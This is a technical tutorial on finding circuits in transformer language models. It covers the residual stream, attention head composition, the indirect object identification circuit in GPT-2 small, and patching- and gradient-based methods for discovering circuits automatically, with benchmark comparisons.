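# Finding circuits in transformers: components, subspaces and causal interventions

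## What a circuit is, and how the parts of a transformer pass information

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a set of connected parts inside the network that carries out some behaviour of the whole. The term comes from research on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the connection weights of the vision network InceptionV1 and found how it builds its curve detectors out of line detectors and cruder curve detectors. Much of the work has since moved to language models, most of which use the transformer architecture.

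A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The transformer is a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately, by passing it through neurons with a nonlinear function. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads. It represents each token position by a vector of 768 numbers. With 124 million parameters, it is tiny by current standards, so exhaustive experiments on it take little compute.

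### The example task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification. They chose it partly because a short procedure solves it: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The fact that this procedure works isn't evidence that the model uses it. To find out what the model does use, they searched its components and found a circuit of 26 attention heads.

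The prompts come in two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. The example above is ABBA because its names are Mary, John, John, and then the answer, Mary. Swapping the first two names gives the BABA prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which has the same answer. A model that always copied the first name would be right on every ABBA prompt and wrong on every BABA prompt, so testing on both orders distinguishes this shortcut from the real task. However, averaging over "the second name in the sentence" across both orders combines the wrong answer from ABBA prompts with the right answer from BABA prompts, so *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the two orders as separate datasets.

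To score the model, researchers mostly use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 examples. In a single prompt, a difference of that size means that the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of the examples, but its average probability was only 49%, because the model also gives probability to everything else that could follow "to". The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names, so it is unaffected by that spread or by any component that only makes names in general more likely. On a similar set of prompts, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports a positive logit difference in about 99% of cases but a correct top prediction in only about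 91%, because a third token can outscore both names.

### The residual stream

Any information about the second "John" that reaches the final "to", where the model has to produce its answer, travels through one shared vector per token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The vector starts as the embedding, which is a learned vector for the token plus, in GPT-2, another for its position. Each component then takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative.

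The stream at any point is therefore a plain sum. Writing $o_i$ for the output of component $i$ at a given token position, and counting the embeddings among the components,

$$x = \sum_i o_i ,$$

where the sum runs over everything in earlier layers (the upstream components). Take a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting layers from 0. Its input at the final "to" is the sum of 119 vectors: 108 head outputs, 9 MLP outputs and the two embeddings, apart from some constant bias terms. This split involves no approximation. It follows from the architecture, and it holds for every prompt and every layer.

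The same sum reaches the output. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. With $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ for the vectors of the two names, the logit difference is

$$x^\top (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) = \sum_i o_i^\top (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}),$$

so that each component has its own direct contribution, in logits, to the choice of Mary over John. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out this decomposition in full and make it the starting point for locating behaviour inside a model.

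The first of two qualifications concerns layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it and again before the unembedding. The scale depends on the whole vector, so the terms are not strictly independent. On a fixed prompt, though, the scale is a known number. If it is held constant, as Ferrando and colleagues do, the operation becomes linear apart from an added constant. Neighbouring weight matrices can then absorb the operation, and every $o_i$ is multiplied by the same factor. But when an experimenter removes a term, the scale changes for all the others. For the final normalisation in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues tried ways of approximating this effect and got results similar to those they got by ignoring it.

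The sum also shows only what each component wrote on this prompt. It doesn't show what later components would have written if an earlier one had written nothing, because they computed their outputs from a stream that already contained the earlier one's contribution. A head in layer 3 may add almost nothing to the logit difference directly and still determine the answer through its effect on heads in layers 7 and 9. Finding that kind of influence requires looking at how heads read from the stream.

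### How an attention head reads and writes

For each destination token $d$, an attention head assigns a weight to every source token $s$ at or before $d$, then copies information from the source tokens in proportion to those weights. If the destination is the final "to", a head that puts nearly all its weight on "Mary" can copy that name to the position where the model predicts the next word.

The weights come from a score. The head multiplies the stream at the destination by a query matrix $W_Q$ and the stream at the source by a key matrix $W_K$, and takes the dot product of the two results. In GPT-2 small each of these matrices turns a vector of 768 numbers into one of 64. Collapsing the two steps into one gives

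$$S_{ds} = \frac{x_d^\top \, W_Q W_K^\top \, x_s}{\sqrt{64}} .$$

The product $W_Q W_K^\top$ is the QK matrix. The expression is bilinear, which means that with either vector held fixed it is linear in the other. Since both vectors are sums of upstream outputs, the score splits as well:

$$S_{ds} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_i \sum_j (o_i^{d})^\top \, W_Q W_K^\top \, o_j^{s} .$$

Each term pairs what one component wrote at the destination with what another wrote at the source. The layer-9 head has 119 × 119 = 14,161 such terms, which add up exactly to the score once the normalisation scales are fixed and the biases accounted for. GPT-2 adds bias vectors to its queries and keys, and many newer models rotate them by an angle that depends on token position. Neither fits the single-matrix formula as it stands. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and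 colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions on the rank of the matrices, one can fold the biases and rotations into the token vectors and keep a single QK matrix per head.

To get from scores to attention weights, the head applies a softmax across all the source tokens:

$$A_{ds} = \frac{e^{S_{ds}}}{\sum_{s'} e^{S_{ds'}}} .$$

The attention weights cannot be split exactly into contributions from each component, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A component therefore affects attention only by changing how one source token's score compares with the others. Suppose there are just two source tokens, with scores 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If an upstream component adds 3 to both scores, the weights stay the same, however large its share of either score. If it adds 3 only to the second score, the second token gets the larger weight.

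What the head then copies depends on a separate pair of matrices. A value matrix $W_V$ compresses each source vector to 64 numbers, and an output matrix $W_O$ expands the result to 768 again. Their product is the OV matrix, and the head's output at the destination is

$$h_d = \sum_{s \le d} A_{ds} \, W_O W_V \, x_s .$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves separate cleanly. The QK matrix determines where information comes from, and the OV matrix determines what information is moved and in what form it arrives. They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all the attention weights, then runs again with the weights frozen at those values. In a transformer without MLP layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in choosing where to attend.

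### Three ways for one head to feed another

A head reads the residual stream through three matrices, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) points out that the indirect object circuit contains an example of each.

In Q-composition, the earlier head writes to the residual stream at the destination token, which changes the later head's query and therefore which tokens it attends to. At the final "to", several heads in layers 7 and 8 write a vector that enters the query of a head in layer 9 and lowers that head's attention to "John". The layer-9 head then attends to "Mary" and copies that name to the output.

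K-composition works on the source token instead. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. Given "A B … A", it attends to B. It depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. In the running example, the earlier head writes at "went" that the token before it was "John". When "John" appears again, the induction head's query there matches the key at "went", so the head attends to "went". Elhage and colleagues found this pair in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, where it was the only significant composition of any kind. They tested their account by feeding the model random tokens, repeated in the same order. Statistics about which word usually follows which are useless on such input, but the induction heads still attended to the right places.

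V-composition changes the information a later head moves but not where that head attends. For example, a head in layer 3 marks the second "John" as a repeated name. A head in layer 7, attending from the final "to" back to the second "John", then copies that mark to the final "to". Two heads composed this way act like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. A model could have a great many of them, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, but removing all of them at once made little difference in the two-layer model they studied.

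The value route is the easiest to trace because it is linear when the attention weights are held fixed. Influence via queries and keys passes through the softmax, which is nonlinear, so any method for tracing it needs a rule for dividing credit among the inputs.

### Why a head touches only a small part of the stream

A head in GPT-2 small computes its query with a matrix that turns the stream's 768 numbers into 64. The query therefore depends on at most 64 of the stream's 768 independent directions, and it does not change if another component writes only along the remaining 704. The key and the value are limited in the same way, each to its own 64 directions. Everything the head writes lies in the 64-dimensional set of vectors that $W_O$ can produce. Such a set of directions is called a subspace. As a result, the QK and OV matrices are 768 by 768 but have a rank of at most 64.

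Whether head 1 feeds head 2 depends on the overlap between the subspace that head 1 writes to and the subspaces that head 2 reads from. The size of head 1's output is a poor guide, because a large vector outside the subspaces head 2 reads from has no direct effect on head 2. Two heads can also use the same stream at the same position without interfering, if their subspaces don't overlap. Merullo and colleagues look for overlaps in the weights using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate pairs of input and output directions.

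The residual stream has too few dimensions for every head to write to its own separate subspace. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small, at 64 dimensions each, could fill 9,216 dimensions, twelve times what the stream has, and the MLP layers write to it as well. Elhage and colleagues expected heavy competition for this space. They saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space by reading what earlier layers wrote and adding its negative to the stream.

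### Features as directions

This crowding also affects what the basic unit of a circuit should be. In this literature, a feature is something inside the model that represents a recognisable property of the input, such as a word being a name or having occurred before. Olah and colleagues already knew that many features do not have a neuron of their own. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers note that if a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

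The residual stream gives even less reason to expect one feature per coordinate. One could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with different numbers in all 768 coordinates but the same behaviour on every input. (Layer normalisation complicates this slightly.) No coordinate of the stream is special, so a feature could lie along any direction. MLP neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about 100 times fewer units when the units were neurons inside the MLP layers than when they were coordinates of the same layers' outputs.

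A further reason is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies the effect in very small networks, including one with five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When all five features are active most of the time, the network stores only the two most important. When each is rarely active, it stores more of them along overlapping directions, because the features seldom occur together and their interference causes little error. In such a network, no neuron corresponds to a single feature.

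Whole heads aren't reliable units of meaning either. A head's output has 64 dimensions and can carry several messages at once. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that steer attention away from "John" write both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Several heads can also write along the same direction together, in which case no single head produces the message alone.

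Researchers have not settled how far the idea of features as directions holds. Under a strong version, every feature is a direction, and the dot product of that direction with the stream measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find good support for a weaker version, in which some features work this way. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties in a model's activations, and adding a direction to the stream often changes behaviour in the expected way. They also list a growing number of counterexamples, including features that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. A method that searches for single directions can miss these features.

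### What counts as a circuit

A model's computation can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each part and an edge wherever the output of one part enters another. A circuit is generally defined as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To test whether a subgraph is responsible, researchers usually ablate everything outside it, for instance by replacing each outside activation with its average over many prompts, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

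The definition of a circuit leaves open what counts as a node. Olah and colleagues used features, connected by the weights between them. Wang and colleagues used attention heads, which they acknowledged was a coarser choice. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) splits each head into four nodes, for query, key, value and output, so that the three kinds of composition become different edges. Arora and colleagues use single neurons or features learned by a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary), and count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes. Coarse nodes keep the graph small enough to test part by part. GPT-2 small, for example, has 156 heads and MLP layers in total. Finer nodes come closer to having a single meaning each, but the graph then has tens of thousands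 of nodes or more.

Definitions of an edge vary just as much. In a graph of components, an edge normally means that one component reads what another wrote, and it is either in the circuit or out. *Circuit Stability* instead gives every edge a real number for its importance. In Franco and colleagues' graphs, each edge carries a signal, which is the part of an upstream output that lies along particular directions of the later head's QK matrix. Two heads may then have several edges between them, each carrying a different signal, where a graph of components has only one.

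A circuit may describe how a model performs a task or how it handles a single prompt. Most methods start from a dataset that represents a task and return one circuit for all of it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that this procedure cannot show when the model handles different prompts in the dataset in different ways. Work on indirect object identification gives this argument some support. Franco and colleagues trace one prompt at a time and find that the circuits in GPT-2 small depend heavily on whether the names come in ABBA or BABA order. However, a circuit found for one prompt may not apply to others.

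In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" operationally, to mean a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance under a stated choice of graph, selection method and test. This makes counts from different papers hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report 26 heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, while Franco and colleagues report an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges per prompt in the same model. The 26 heads are counted for the task as a whole, whereas the nodes are heads, MLP layers and embeddings counted separately at each token position where they play a part, so the figures do not contradict each other.

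## Finding a circuit of whole components by patching

Attention weights can suggest what each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small does, but showing which heads matter for choosing "Mary" takes an intervention. Early work on transformers treated attention weights as explanations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the experiments that undermined this practice. Researchers could change a model's attention weights drastically without changing its predictions, and some heads with high attention weights were dispensable.

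*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that many earlier circuit studies had followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produces it and a score. They decide what the nodes of the graph will be, then repeatedly patch activations and discard whatever turns out not to matter.

### Contrast prompts and scores

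The behaviour should be narrow, so that patching finds one circuit rather than a mixture of several. Common choices include indirect object identification and the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17.

Activation patching runs the model on one prompt while replacing some activation with its value from another, so each prompt needs a contrast prompt. Wang and colleagues made theirs by putting three different random names into the three name slots, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer. A component that only detects that there is a name at a given position produces much the same output on both prompts, so patching it changes little and it stays out of the circuit. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues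 (2025), in *RelP*, instead swapped the subject and the indirect object, which keeps both names but reverses the answer. The choice of contrast prompt therefore determines which part of the computation the experiment can detect.

One advantage of using a value from another prompt is that the model actually produces it. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, which is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. No choice is best in every case, though. Conmy and colleagues also tested their search on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The search performed poorly with values from contrast prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

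The usual score is the logit difference. An alternative is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved. It reflects changes to every token, including ones irrelevant to the task, and it is never negative, so it cannot show whether a component helps or hurts the right answer. Even so, Conmy and colleagues' search recovered the indirect object circuit better with KL divergence than with the logit difference.

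### Two directions of patching

Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the contrast prompt, $m$ the score and $c$ a component. Patching can start from the good run, on $x$, and corrupt one component by giving it the output it had on $x'$. Researchers call this noising:

$$\text{noising}(c) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid c \leftarrow c(x')\big).$$

It can also start from the bad run, on $x'$, and restore one component to its output on $x$, which is called denoising:

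$$\text{denoising}(c) = m\big(x' \mid c \leftarrow c(x)\big) - m(x').$$

In both cases, all later components recompute their outputs, so the result includes all of $c$'s downstream effects. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) treats noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same part. Noising tends to miss parts that have a substitute. If two heads each write "Mary" strongly enough to decide the answer alone, corrupting either one leaves the answer intact, so noising gives both a score near zero, whereas restoring either one in the bad run brings the answer back. Denoising tends to miss parts that work only in combination with others. For example, a head that copies "Mary" to the output needs a signal marking which name to avoid, and it also needs "Mary" to be present.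 If an experimenter restores only the signal, in a run on the sentence about Alice, Tom and Paul, the head can at best copy "Alice", and the score for Mary over John does not recover. Corrupting the same signal in the good run does lower the score.

With a well-chosen contrast, patching can also show what information a component carries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues built prompts that reversed the name, the position or both, and patched in the heads' outputs from those prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the name reversed, to −0.99 with the position reversed and to −3.16 with both reversed. The formula $2.31p + 0.99t$ approximates these results with a mean error of 7% of the starting value, where $p$ and $t$ are 1 for the original position and name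 and −1 for the reversed ones. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name.

### Path patching and the circuit in GPT-2 small

Patching a head shows that it matters but not how its influence reaches the output. It might write the answer directly or change what a later head attends to. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one sender head on one receiver, such as the query of a later head. It takes four runs:

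1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and store every activation.
2. Do the same on the original prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from run 1 and every other head's output frozen at its value from run 2. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver, to the value recorded in run 3. Everything after the receiver recomputes. The fall in the logit difference measures the importance of the path.

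Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route that passes through a third head. The MLP layers still recompute, so a "direct" path may run through them. Runs 1 and 2 can be reused for every sender. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending the method to any number of paths.

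The search works backwards from the output. Only a few heads have a large effect when the final residual stream is the receiver. Three, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head's number within it), raise the logit difference. From the final "to", their attention weight on "Mary" averages 0.59. To test whether these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these three the name mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

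The name that the name movers copy depends on their query, so the query is the next receiver. The four heads that influence it are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These inhibition heads (S-inhibition heads in the original, where S stands for the subject) attend from the final "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. When Wang and colleagues patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

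An inhibition head attends to the second "John", but the signal it passes on is about the position of the first, so some earlier head must have moved that information to the second. Path patching with the inhibition heads' values as the receiver finds two duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to "went". The induction heads depend on two previous token heads through K-composition. When Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with the position information altered, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but not the position had under 8% of that effect. Three more heads, with less clear attention patterns, act through the inhibition heads' keys.

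To check that they had missed no copies, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and a new round of path patching found eight backup name movers. Half of them closely resemble the name movers, while the rest behave in various ways, including two that attend to both names equally and copy both. The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven types:

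| Type | Heads | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | names, writing against them |
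| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

The evidence is stronger for the name movers than for the duplicate token heads, because the copying test examines the name movers' weights directly and Wang and colleagues didn't have time to run a comparable test on the duplicate token heads. They also left the MLP layers out of the circuit. Ablating any one of these layers except the first does little harm, but ablating all the later ones together destroys the behaviour, so the circuit is missing something they contribute.

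### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each receiver by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It begins with the full graph $G$ and works back from the output. At each node it tries removing every incoming edge $e$ in turn, which means giving that edge its value from the contrast prompt. If $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, the edge goes for good when

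$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau ,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the outputs of the two graphs and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. In GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for the greater-than task. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The results depend on the threshold, the contrast prompts and, in one case, the order in which the algorithm visits the edges. The main drawback is cost. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out, ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

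Attribution patching avoids those passes by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. If an edge carries the vector $e$ on the original prompt and $e'$ on the contrast prompt, its score is

$$\Delta_e m = (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial e} .$$

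This is the change in $m$ that the patch would cause if $m$ were a linear function of $e$. Two forward passes give $e$ and $e'$ for all edges, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. KL divergence cannot be used as $m$ here because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched, so its gradient is zero for every edge.

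On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand, even though its estimates were poor. When Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on a task about Python documentation, the correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$) and the estimates were about twice the measured effects overall. A rough ranking was evidently enough to recover most of the right edges. Syed and colleagues also note that circuits found by hand are themselves imperfect. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain, which worked better than EAP alone.

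### Why a single gradient misleads

A gradient measures the slope of the score at the original prompt. The estimate is wrong if the slope changes between the original prompt and the contrast prompt, and it can be wrong by orders of magnitude where a function has flattened out.

When a head's attention softmax is saturated, attribution patching can assign almost no effect to an upstream component that determines where the head attends. Suppose the head has two source tokens. The softmax gives the first a weight of $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between their scores. On the original prompt $z = 8$, so the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z)) \approx 0.0003$. If patching the upstream component lowers $z$ by 10, to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12. The estimate from the gradient is a fall of about 0.003.

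MLP neurons can cause the same error. A neuron that is firmly off on the original prompt has a slope near zero, even if the patch would switch it on. The initial slope can also overestimate an effect. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved one badly estimated edge from its original value to its contrast value, the score rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

The standard repair is to take the slope at several points along the way and average. This is the method of integrated gradients. *Unboxing the Black Box* credits Hanna and colleagues with bringing it to EAP, and the combination is known as EAP-IG. With $m$ evaluated at $K$ points between the contrast and the original run, the score of an edge becomes

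$$(e' - e)^\top \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial e} \right|_{x' + \frac{k}{K}(x - x')} ,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ now stand for the embedded prompts. Some versions blend the two runs inside the model instead, by applying every patch partially. In the example above, five points give an estimated fall of 0.75 and ten points give 0.82, against the true 0.88. The price is $K$ backward passes in place of one, and the selected edges vary with the sample of prompts.

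Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the circuit instead of scoring edges one by one. Each edge gets a mask $\alpha_e$ between 0 and 1 and carries the mixture $\alpha_e e + (1-\alpha_e) e'$. With the model's own weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise, in outline,

$$\ell(\alpha) + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of edges kept}),$$

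where $\ell$ measures the loss of the behaviour and $\lambda$ sets the price of an edge. Since the number of edges is not differentiable, such methods train a smooth random stand-in for it. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, note the costs: training can be unstable, the sparsity setting needs tuning, and each circuit size needs a new run. Their comparison used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of models and tasks. Over 12 pairings of a model with a task, edge pruning averaged 2.53 and EAP-IG 1.56 on the benchmark's main score. But edge pruning did worse than EAP-IG on all three tasks with Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google.

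### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the speed of attribution patching but replaces the gradient in the backward pass with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes credit back through a network using a different rule for each kind of operation. For layer normalisation, the rule treats the scale as a constant. Normalisation discards the length of the final residual stream, so the ordinary gradient along the stream's own direction is zero and the credit given to the stream's parts cancels out. For an MLP neuron, the rule treats the nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number.

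Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the fast estimates from attribution patching and RelP with the results of activation patching on 100 indirect object prompts. For MLP outputs, the correlation rose from 0.195 with attribution patching to 0.992 with RelP in GPT-2 small, and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, attribution patching already correlated well (0.979), and RelP was slightly worse (0.962). RelP also helped less in Qwen2 7B, the largest model they tried, where no correlation exceeded 0.63.

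Matryoshka Attribution is a form of mask training that removes the need to choose a circuit size in advance. Every component has a learned score $s_c$. At each training step the method draws a random budget $k$ and sets the masks to

$$\alpha_c = \sigma(s_c + b_k),$$

choosing the shift $b_k$ so that the masks add up to $k$. Components with low masks receive mostly their contrast values, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because the budget changes at every step, a single run produces a ranking from which one can read off circuits of any size, each contained in the next, like the dolls of the name. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Their method departs from it as training goes on.

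The table gives average results for circuits of whole components on the benchmark's validation data. "Retained score" adds up how much of the logit difference remains as the circuit grows, with everything outside it patched. A random ranking gets about 0.25. "Compactness" is the share of prompts on which the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one, averaged with more weight on small circuits.

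| Method | Retained score | Compactness | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 backward |
| Relevance patching | 0.72 | 0.26 | 100–1,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 backward |
| Real patching, denoising | 0.28 | 0.06 | 63,000–144,000 forward |
| Real patching, noising | 1.15 | 0.41 | 63,000–144,000 forward |
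| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 backward |

Denoising one component at a time is hardly better than chance at building a circuit, as one would expect if most components work only in combination with others. Noising does much better, but integrated gradients outperform even exact measurements of single components and take far less compute. Relevance patching looks weaker here than in the paper that introduced it. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, it scores 0.25, no better than a random ranking. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correlated estimates within one type of component, whereas the benchmark requires ranking heads and MLP layers correctly in a single list. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods err mostly in where they rank the MLP layers.

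Matryoshka Attribution leads clearly on retained score but barely on compactness. Its lead on retained score is larger for circuits made of edges, where it scores 6.59 on average and 10.59 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. A circuit that exactly matched the model would score about 1, so the selected edges produce a much larger logit difference than the whole model. This is probably because the search leaves out parts that reduce the difference, such as the negative name movers. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the score and introduced compactness to offset it.

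Vaidyanathan and colleagues question scoring components one at a time, because a backup head can hide the importance of the head it replaces. Their method, JuntaLearner, samples sets of heads, corrupts all the heads in a set at once, and learns which heads belong in the most damaging sets. The sets start large and shrink during training. On five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads it ranked highest damaged the behaviour more than removing those chosen by EAP-IG or Matryoshka Attribution. Relative to that damage, it also harmed other tasks less.

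All these methods need contrast prompts, which are hard to write for a task such as solving mathematics problems in several steps. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, do without them. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 and train the gates on ordinary text prediction, minimising

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

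The second term pushes gates towards 1 when $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 when it is negative. Nam and colleagues train the gates once with each sign of $\lambda$, from the same starting point. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays open when $\lambda$ is negative, interferes with the task if its gate stays shut when $\lambda$ is positive, and is irrelevant if its gate moves where the term pushes it in both runs. In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 64% of heads were irrelevant to tasks on syntax and common sense, compared with 39% for mathematics.

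The heads' roles were unstable across training runs. In ten runs with different random seeds, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once, but on the syntax task under 2% facilitated every time. Nam and colleagues infer that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, any of which can perform the task. The gates also don't show what a head computes. A variant of the method narrows down the possibilities by training the gates to preserve one form of a task and destroy another. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, gates trained this way on five other tasks reduced accuracy at forming plurals from 98% to 92% when the model was given examples, and from 98% to 0% when it was given an instruction.

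### For and against whole components

Heads and MLP layers are built into the model, so researchers can list them without training anything. Because the residual stream adds their outputs together, researchers can also separate those outputs exactly. Kadem and Zheng stress that heads in the same layer compute independently, so removing one leaves the others working. GPT-2 small has few enough components that researchers can patch every one.

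Researchers can also use the resulting circuits to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, whose name was already repeated, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

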